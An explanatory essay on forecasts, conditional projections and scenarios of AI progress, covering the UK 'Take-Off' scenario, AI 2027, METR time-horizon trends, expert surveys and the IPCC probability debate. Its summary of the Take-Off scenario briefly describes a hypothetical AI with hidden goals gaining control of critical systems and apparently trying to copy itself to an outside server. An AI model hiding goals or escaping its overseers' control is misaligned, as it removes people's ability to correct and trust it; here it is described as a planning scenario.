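# Publishing conditional projections of AI capability and risk under deep uncertainty

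## Forecasts, projections, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Governments, research groups and AI companies publish descriptions of what AI might do by some future year. A few are forecasts, but many are conditional. They describe what would follow if progress kept its present pace, or if AI began to speed up AI research, without predicting whether either will happen. Often the publishers cannot tell which condition will hold.

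The "Take-Off" scenario is one such description. It is the last of five in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK Government Office for Science published in June 2026. In this scenario, automated AI research has set off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A public-private partnership in the United States controls those systems, China has nationalised its own AI sector, and each side neglects safety because it fears the other. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training and now has control over critical systems. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Unemployment is above recession levels, while the economy grows as it did in the post-war boom.

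Much of it is in the present tense, like a news report from 2030. Yet the Office states that its scenarios are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood was outside the scope of the work. It expects the real future to mix elements of all five. It also left out new UK government policies so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. The Office therefore claims only that Take-Off is internally consistent, that present knowledge does not rule it out, and that departments should check their plans against it.

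### One sentence under five labels

A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen, with or without a probability. A conditional projection is a statement of what would follow if certain assumptions held, and the person making it need not believe they will hold. Climate scientists depend on this distinction. *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), uses the wording of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. It defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and a projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. A modeller can run the projection without thinking those emissions are likely.

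A scenario describes one way the future could go and is usually one of a set. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines it as a plausible description based on internally consistent assumptions, and says it is neither a prediction nor a forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term planning, takes "plausible" to mean that each event follows from those before it. Some participants may think a plausible scenario exceedingly unlikely, but nobody should be able to prove it impossible.

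In a stress test, planners check whether a plan would still work in a harsh scenario. A reasonable worst case is a severe scenario that planners consider credible enough to prepare for but do not expect. Take-Off looks like a reasonable worst case, but the Office does not call it one, and its glossary has no entry for the term.

The table puts one claim about 2030 under each label.

| Label | The claim | What would show the publisher wrong |
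|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. | Experts still lead in 2030. |
| Conditional projection | If automated research speeds up AI progress from 2028, AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. | Automated research does speed up progress, and experts still lead. |
| Scenario | It is 2030, and AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work. | The story contradicts itself or known facts. |
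| Stress test | Suppose AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. Would the plan still work? | A mistake about how the plan would fare; nothing that happens in 2030 counts. |
| Reasonable worst case | Prepare for AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030. | Good evidence that the case is not credible, or that a worse one is. |

A scenario can come to be treated as a forecast when it is reused, even if its wording stays the same. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Office's scenarios for its own planning. It kept Take-Off and the two scenarios in which AI progress continues at its present rate, and it treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption. That makes sense as a test of whether hospitals and care homes could cope with very capable AI. But the department set aside "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028, and a plan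 that counts on AI to save money might fail in that scenario. Anyone who saw the department's version first could also easily mistake high AI capability for the government's forecast, when it is only one possibility.

The Office does not keep its own labels apart either. Alongside the scenarios, it lists key findings, including that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that the market for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is expected to stay highly concentrated. It asks readers not to treat these findings as predictions, but they appear to be predictions. The finding on concentration is also hard to reconcile with the Office's "Open Frontier" scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If the Office expects concentration, it implies that Open Frontier is one of the less likely futures.

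### What could happen, what will happen, what should happen

The Office's scenarios are exploratory, meaning that they describe what could happen. Such scenarios come in sets because one alone is inadequate; Lempert and colleagues compare it to a stool with one leg. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five, including one in which capability plateaus. *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (Partnership on AI, 2026) announced a workshop at which people from unions, industry and civil society would spend two days exploring two imagined versions of 2030, one slow and one fast, and then work backwards to what they should start doing in 2026.

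A forecast-like scenario tells a single story, sometimes with a few branches, that its authors present as roughly what they expect. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published in April 2025. It describes a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) month by month.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different type of scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A* is normative, meaning that it describes what people should do. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one it considers plausible enough to aim for. In the summary by the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while existing ones stay in use. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development, and for the next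 five years it holds AI at the level of the best human experts. By 2035 AI does about 85 per cent of all labour, the economy grows by about 100 per cent a year, and each American receives an annual dividend of around a million dollars. The cap stays in place until 2039 while researchers work out how to train honest AI and verify that it is honest, and superintelligence follows from 2040 onwards.

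The authors did not predict such an agreement, so it would be a mistake to mark the plan down in 2029 because none had appeared. Critics can ask whether the plan is desirable, whether it is feasible, and whether another plan is better. One reader, commenting beneath the group's announcement, questioned its feasibility. This reader argued that the authors assume political leaders will see AI by 2028 as a race with China towards superintelligence, and never consider that the US government might take over the AI companies.

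Still, Plan A depends on claims about what will happen. Its story includes the conditional projection that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The authors also put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 30 per cent. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian article on the plan published by Qubit, says this position is not extreme among AI safety researchers, but that the wider scientific community is far from agreeing on it. A reader who rejects both the date and the percentage has much less reason to want a ten-year delay, even if the dividend is attractive.

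### Deep uncertainty

The usual reason for publishing several futures without saying which to expect is deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, three things:

1. which conceptual models describe the relationships among the forces that will shape the future;
2. which probability distributions represent the uncertainty about the key variables in those models;
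3. how to value the possible outcomes.

They join the three with "and/or", so any one of them is enough.

An earlier form of this definition comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. A fire insurer faces risk in this sense because past records show how often similar houses burn, even though nobody knows which house will burn next. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. The arrival of AI that outperforms human experts is a very good example.

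Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether a measurable probability exists. Lempert and colleagues define deep uncertainty to include disagreement as well as ignorance, and to cover values as well as facts. Two governments could accept the same probability for every outcome and still face deep uncertainty together because they want different outcomes.

Knight observed that a person who faces a single case still states an estimate as a probability and "feels" towards it as towards any other, but lacks the run of similar cases that would show whether the estimate was any good. The Government Office for Science goes further, writing that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". For AI this seems too strong, since by 2029 everyone will have a fair idea whether progress slowed in 2028. Lempert and colleagues themselves allow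 that science might produce agreement on a physical quantity, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, while other questions, such as whether new technology will make emissions cheap to cut, stay open.

### Which parts apply to AI

Disagreement about models is common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They disagree about whether scaling up present methods will suffice, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly capability will increase. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and human researchers directed and checked it.

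The same evidence can support different scenarios. One much-cited measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The Government Office for Science gives a figure of 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, at a success rate of about half, and mentions early signs that tasks of several weeks may follow. It also cautions that these are structured tasks with checkable results, and that the measure does not directly cover messier work. An analyst who extends the trend to all office work can end up near Take-Off, while one who gives more weight to the caution can end up near Slow Burn.

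Many people offer probabilities, but they do not agree. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A year earlier, the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. Changing the wording of the question can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s, while some heads of AI laboratories say one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but much of it remains when the definitions match. The field also lacks resolved forecasts that could be used to check who is well calibrated, so Knight's group of cases is missing here too. The uncertainty is not equally deep everywhere, and Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing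 power and investment do have real predictive value.

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently even when they accept an identical forecast. Plan A drew this kind of disagreement immediately. It proposes that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Semafor noted criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Some of that disagreement is about probabilities, but a person who minds lost growth more than a small chance of catastrophe would oppose a slowdown even if they and Plan A's supporters agreed on the odds.

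### What a publisher has to decide

An organisation that has written a scenario has several separate decisions to make about it, which deep uncertainty does not settle. The first is whether to release the scenario, since the organisation could instead use it privately to test its own plans.

A body that publishes scenarios must decide which ones to include. When the Government Office for Science built its original set, it had experts vote to cut a shortlist to five. Lempert and colleagues argue that any small selection is ultimately arbitrary and will miss futures that matter. They propose having a computer generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios, which suits analysts better than ministers with little time. Politics can also narrow the selection. Lempert and colleagues say that because the IPCC's emissions scenarios of the late 1990s were the product of a UN consensus, their makers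 did not design them to produce any deeply unpleasant future.

A publisher must also decide whether to attach probabilities to the futures it describes. In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel distinguish cases where analysts can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them from milder cases where analysts can rank them by likelihood without giving numbers. A publisher can therefore say that one future is less likely than another without assigning a probability to either.

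The Office wrote the scenarios to give British officials a shared baseline across departments, but it made them public and hopes that other governments and industry will find them useful. It made the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025, so on release the scenarios reflected a view of AI's future that was already well over a year old. The Office rewrote every scenario for the June 2026 edition.

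## What a conditional projection claims and how to check it

Most conditional projections about AI have the form "if A, then B by date T". The earlier example was "if automated research speeds up AI progress from 2028, AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2030". Someone who publishes a conditional projection claims only that B would follow from A, not that A or B will happen.

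To get from there to the chance of B, a reader needs two more judgements: how likely A is, and how likely B is without A. Probability theory combines them as follows, where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A happens:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of overtaking experts by 2030 if automated research speeds up progress, and a 5 per cent chance if it does not. If the analyst gives the speed-up a 20 per cent chance, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. A newspaper that leaves out the condition and reports an 80 per cent chance has quadrupled the analyst's estimate. A colleague who agrees with both conditional figures but gives the speed-up a 70 per cent chance would put the overall chance at 57.5 per cent.

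Separating A from the link between A and B also helps when interpreting new evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks a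 shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much the extra labour raises total research effort.

### Correlation, cause and scoring

A high P(B | A) does not show that A would cause B. For example, cheap computing power might make it easier to automate research and also improve AI directly. Progress would then be fast in years with a lot of automated research even if the automation contributed nothing, and banning it would not slow progress. This matters because officials mostly want to know what their own actions would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening doesn't help a decision-maker much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, which is a causal question.

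Progress at Anthropic had sped up while its researchers were using AI heavily, and METR had to judge whether the AI use was the cause. Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out extra computing power. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can see the correlation but cannot check much of the case that AI caused the speed-up.

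A projection that B will happen by date T if A happens has only one outcome that counts clearly against it, which is that A happens and B does not happen by T. If A never happens, nobody can score the projection, so a publisher can attach a dramatic B to an unlikely A at little risk to its reputation. The word "could" reduces that risk further, because "if A, AI could do B" can still be true when A happens and B does not. If the publisher gave B an 80 per cent chance given A, one failure proves little, because well-calibrated forecasts at 80 per cent should be wrong one time in five.

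### Projecting a time horizon to December 2027

In many AI projections the condition is simply that a trend continues, and the trend is usually METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs an AI system several times on each task and fits a curve:

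p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the predicted chance that the AI succeeds, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

The term "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

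METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. If that horizon, rounded to 12 hours, doubles every d months, the projection for December 2027, 22 months after the release, is 12 × 2^(22/d) hours. METR (2026) published the three growth rates below in January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Condition from February 2026 | Where the rate comes from | Horizon in December 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
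|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Assumed, for comparison | 12 hours | About a third of a week |
| Doubling every 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 (196 days, rounded up) | About 106 hours | Under 3 |
| Doubling every 4 months | METR's trend since 2023 (131 days, rounded down) | About 543 hours | About 14 |
| Doubling every 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 2,200 hours | About 55 |

Each row is true by arithmetic, unlike the projection about automated research. If the horizon doubles every four months for 22 months, it must reach about 543 hours, and no observation could refute that. The disagreement is about which condition will hold and what a horizon that long would mean.

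All three rates come from the same chart with different starting years, so better statistics will not settle the choice between them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's human completion times in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. Choosing a rate requires a view about why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, forecast that the recent pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

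In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's enlarged suite, GPT-4o (2024) scored about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) scored about an hour. Models crossed the easier range during the period used to estimate the 89-day rate, so that rate is probably too fast to extend.

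The starting point is even less certain than the rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Over 22 months, the slow seven-month doubling time gives about 583 hours from a start of 66, more than the 543 hours that the four-month doubling time gives from a start of 12. METR (2026) also found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Rounding the doubling time from 131 days to four months raises the projection from about 415 hours to 543. In a METR (2026) note, one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

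METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite behind these figures, and only the stall row falls below that limit. In January the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which METR had timed people on just five, and no task was longer than 30 hours. The suite therefore could not confirm a horizon of 106 hours, let alone 2,200. The problem appeared within three months, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May at about 16 hours. The seven-month rate gives 16 hours for May, the four-month rate gives 20 and the 89-day rate gives 24. The suite cannot be used to distinguish between these rates because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

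METR has since updated the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. METR's published figure was seven months, and a reader who used four instead would get a projection for December 2027 that is five times too high.

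B also needs careful interpretation, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On this work, the agents' success rate is near half for tasks of about two to four hours, far below METR's 16 hours. A horizon of 543 hours on METR's suite would therefore not mean that AI could do every three-month task in a researcher's job.

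Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten human survival. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 per cent in March, so it doubled in seven months, and success on messy work is rising along with success on tidy tasks. But the chart is a poor guide to the level AI has reached on messy work.

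### "Experts expect AGI in 2050"

A headline can omit the condition in a survey question, whereas the condition in a trend projection is at least visible. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

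The question had two parts. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this if it happened at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median answers as 80 per cent and 2050. A median year of 2050 means a 50 per cent chance by then, given that it happens before 2100. The chance without that condition is

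0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40 per cent. On these figures the typical expert thinks it more likely than not that the panel will not have recognised AGI by 2050.

The institute also reported a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, again given that it happens. Without that condition, the chances are 20 and 60 per cent. The unconditional chance reaches one half when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which a straight line between the published points puts at about 2057. Quoting the conditional median of 2050 without its condition therefore gives a date around seven years too early. The institute's own heading omits the condition ("a median forecast that it will occur by 2050"), but the text underneath includes it.

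Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95, 80 and 30 per cent, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives, at 50, 20 and 90 per cent. The medians are 80 and 50, which multiply to 40 per cent. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 47.5, 16 and 27 per cent, with a median of 27. In practice, people who think AGI is likely probably also expect it sooner, which would keep the true median closer to 40. The institute could find the exact figure by multiplying each panelist's answers before taking the median.

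The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which could lag behind the technology or run ahead of it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a blogger, titotal, explained an error in how it had presented a question of the same type.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Readers can already check the earliest predictions in *AI 2027*. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's claims about 2025. For claims with numbers, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, it compared the real rate of progress with the scenario's. A measure that moved as fast as the scenario predicted scored 1, and one that moved half as fast scored 0.5. The combined scores gave an overall pace of about 65 per cent of the scenario's, which the group later raised to about 75 per cent. It judged the descriptive claims separately and found most of them on pace.

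Scores on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, illustrate the arithmetic. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread started by tdo (2025), Aaron Staley noted that the best score was about 64 per cent when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario projected 85 per cent by the end of August, and the best system had reached 75. The score had therefore risen by 11 of the projected 21 points, or about half.

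The overall pace may not hold for the rest of the scenario, because *AI 2027* has AI speeding up its own development, so its later months depend on a process that had barely begun in 2025. If the pace did hold, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would stretch to about 51 at 65 per cent, ending in mid-2029, or to 44 at 75 per cent, ending in December 2028. Good marks for 2025 provide very little evidence about whether automated research would lead to superintelligence within a year, which is the claim most critics reject. The average also depends on which measures the graders include and how they weight them. And if governments had read the scenario and acted on it, a missed prediction might not mean that the projection was wrong.

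By November 2026 two commentators disagreed about whether events were running ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put them several months ahead, citing METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that they were falling further behind, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete inside the company at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Both could be right about their own measure, since research can get faster while agents still fail at long tasks, if people give them the short ones. Zvi's measure is closer to what drives the scenario, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for it, whereas Naam's numbers are published.

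A benchmark can also change after a projection has been checked against it. In August 2025, one reader of that thread took GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth in *AI 2027*. When METR enlarged its task suite the following January, its estimate of the same model's 50 per cent horizon rose by 55 per cent, to 3 hours 34 minutes.

### An official extrapolation

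A cautious official projection has fared differently from *AI 2027*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments and published in February, projected that if the trend continued, AI systems would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The projection used an 80 per cent success rate, so it should be compared with METR's 80 per cent horizon.

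During its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute recorded that figure as 1.5 hours on 20 April and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview. AI had reached the lower edge of "several hours" more than seven months before 2027 began. Even if the figure then doubled only every seven months, it would reach 24 hours, or three working days, in early 2028. So far the projection looks too slow, though that judgement rests on one model and a noisy measure. Some of the rise since the report may also come from METR's correction in March of a modelling mistake that had been lowering 80 per cent horizons.

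The 50 per cent horizon would have suggested much more progress. Mythos Preview scored about 16 hours, or two working days, on that measure, so AI would have seemed close to the 2030 milestone in May 2026. Marcus objected to this kind of reading at the time in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that 50 per cent is a low bar and does not measure reliability.

The institute's own forecasters did worse than the official report. They expected the 80 per cent horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and it had nearly reached that length before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80 per cent success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months from 3 hours 6 minutes, it will reach eight hours in early 2027, so progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date to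 be right.

### Making a projection checkable

Readers could test the official extrapolation because it specified a kind of task, a date and a measure that someone else publishes. The projection about automated research lacks most of this. "Speeds up AI progress" could mean a gain of 10 per cent or a factor of ten, and "nearly all cognitive work" has no agreed test. A checkable version might read: "If an outside evaluator with access to company data finds by the end of 2028 that AI has at least tripled the rate of progress at a leading developer, AI will outperform experts on the following tests by the end of 2030." It would need to list the tests, and naming the evaluator would help.

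A publisher with several scenarios can also name indicators, which are observations that would show which scenario is under way. An indicator is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. A longer time horizon next year is likely both under steady progress and in "Take-Off", the UK government's scenario of rapid self-improvement, so it would barely help to distinguish them. If another observation were 60 per cent likely under Take-Off and 10 per cent likely under steady progress, seeing it would multiply the odds of Take-Off relative to steady progress by six.

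Tests of judgement may come closer to this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends on choosing what to work on, so a sudden improvement in judgement would be better evidence for Take-Off than another doubling on coding tasks.

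Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds that should make planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. Outsiders can observe the first but depend on developers for information about the second, and OpenAI has argued that the law should require AI laboratories to track and report such indicators. A single percentage could still hide large differences between tasks. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

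Projections also go out of date, sometimes within months. One research group used data up to April 2026 to project the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. In its median projection, the time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated the model's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Sarma and colleagues argue that if the largest changes come in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow.

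Setting a revision date in advance stops a publisher from updating only when the news makes it look good. The leaders of the AI Futures Project moved their own dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Readers can learn from these changes only because the old dates are still public. METR keeps a dated log of changes to its chart and still shows the original time horizons beside the new ones. Anyone checking an old projection can therefore use the measurements its author had.

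## Whether published scenarios should carry probabilities

The UK government's five scenarios carry no probabilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios in February 2026, four months before the UK's, also without probabilities. Both sets range from slower progress to AI that outperforms people at almost all cognitive work, so a department that wants to base spending on them has to get probabilities elsewhere.

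### How the UK and the OECD built their sets

The Government Office for Science settled its method in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It picked five factors that it considered both important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that were implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

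For the 2026 edition, the Office kept the method and most of the factors. It separated the effect on jobs from adoption, since people might use AI widely without losing work to it. It also moved constraints on progress into the capability factor and renamed safety "security". To balance the risks in the set with opportunities, it added a scenario called "Augmented Growth", in which AI brings an economic boom and many new jobs. The Office scored each of the resulting six factors from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and wrote up five of them.

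The experts voted for variety, so the number of scenarios of each kind does not show how likely that kind is. Progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. A reader who treats all five as equally likely will give a take-off a 20 per cent chance. If the Office had written a second take-off scenario, the same reasoning would have given 33 per cent.

The Office put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and it would have struggled to estimate them for the scenarios as written. The real future could mix several scenarios, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. Each scenario also combines six features. If each feature independently had a 50 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all six occurring would be less than 2 per cent. Probabilities would suit the three trajectories underlying the scenarios (progress slows, continues or takes off)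 much better, because by 2030 the world will have followed roughly one of them.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four OECD scenarios, each with two variants, built around one main variable, the speed of AI progress. As a working paper, it does not represent the OECD's official view. It uses evidence up to October 2025.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Variants |
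|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | AI as a narrow tool; simple AI agents |
| Progress Slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Simple robots; socially limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Forgetful AI; digital-only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | Artificial general intelligence; superintelligence |

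The paper scores AI on nine scales, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven of them and 4 on the two that involve physical work. The general intelligence variant raises those two to 5, and the superintelligence variant also raises the other seven above 5.

The extreme scenario, Progress Accelerates, differs from the one below it by a modest assumption. To estimate how long a task AI could complete in this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues extended past trends but made each doubling in task length take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes seven months, about 15 doublings fit between late 2025 and mid-2030, compared with eight at a steady seven months, and the tasks end up more than 100 times longer than at the steady pace. Hobbs and colleagues do not estimate how likely such a speed-up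 is.

Hobbs and colleagues decided against assigning probabilities to their scenarios because the uncertainty was too great. But they also interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whose expectations for AI performance in 2030 matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some thought it could include superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even over several decades.

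The OECD had something close to a ranking, with the two middle scenarios ahead of the two extremes, although it did not present it as one. The ranking would have been weak because it rested on nine people's answers, and none of the eight interview questions was about likelihood. Someone who expects steady progress might give a take-off a 5 per cent chance or a 30 per cent chance.

### The dispute among climate scientists

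A quarter of a century ago, climate scientists argued about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions over the 21st century. It gave none of them a probability and stated that there was no "best-guess" scenario.

Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that governments could not decide what to do about warming without some idea of how likely it was. Schneider argued that users would supply their own odds if the people who knew the scenarios best gave none. By July 2001, only weeks later, climate modellers who needed a spread of future emissions had assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely and used that assumption to calculate probabilities for future warming.

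Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the emissions scenarios. They argued that probabilities for social choices are not meaningful. The climate's response to carbon dioxide is a physical quantity that can be estimated more precisely with better measurements. But emissions in 2100 depend on what governments, companies and households decide over a century that will happen only once, so there is no frequency to measure.

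This argument is most convincing when the choices belong to the reader. The probability that ministers will regulate AI is little help to a minister deciding whether to do so. The UK scenarios avoid this problem by leaving out new UK policy, so any probabilities attached to them would have to be conditional on there being none. But UK officials do not control whether American companies automate their research, and governments routinely have to judge what other countries and companies will do. Such judgements are hard to verify, for the reason Knight gave, but they still have meaning, because someone who puts the probability of a take-off at 5 per cent should accept bets that someone who puts it at 50 per cent would refuse. A take-off also depends on technical facts that nobody chooses, such as whether a shortage of computing power would hold automated research back.

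In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC accepted that scientists cannot avoid subjective judgements of likelihood about many important climatic events. It therefore allowed degrees of belief about the climate, but refused them for emissions. But a probability for warming in 2100 requires a probability for emissions too, unless scientists give a separate warming probability for each emissions scenario.

By 2004 Nakicenovic was defending a narrower position. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accepted probability distributions for many physical quantities but opposed asking experts for a consensus on the rest. They expected officials to trust whichever experts' odds suited the policies those officials already favoured, and to take any published distribution as a fact about the world, even when an analyst meant it only as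 a summary of many model runs. They also thought a demand for precise numbers could draw researchers towards the parts of a problem that are easiest to quantify.

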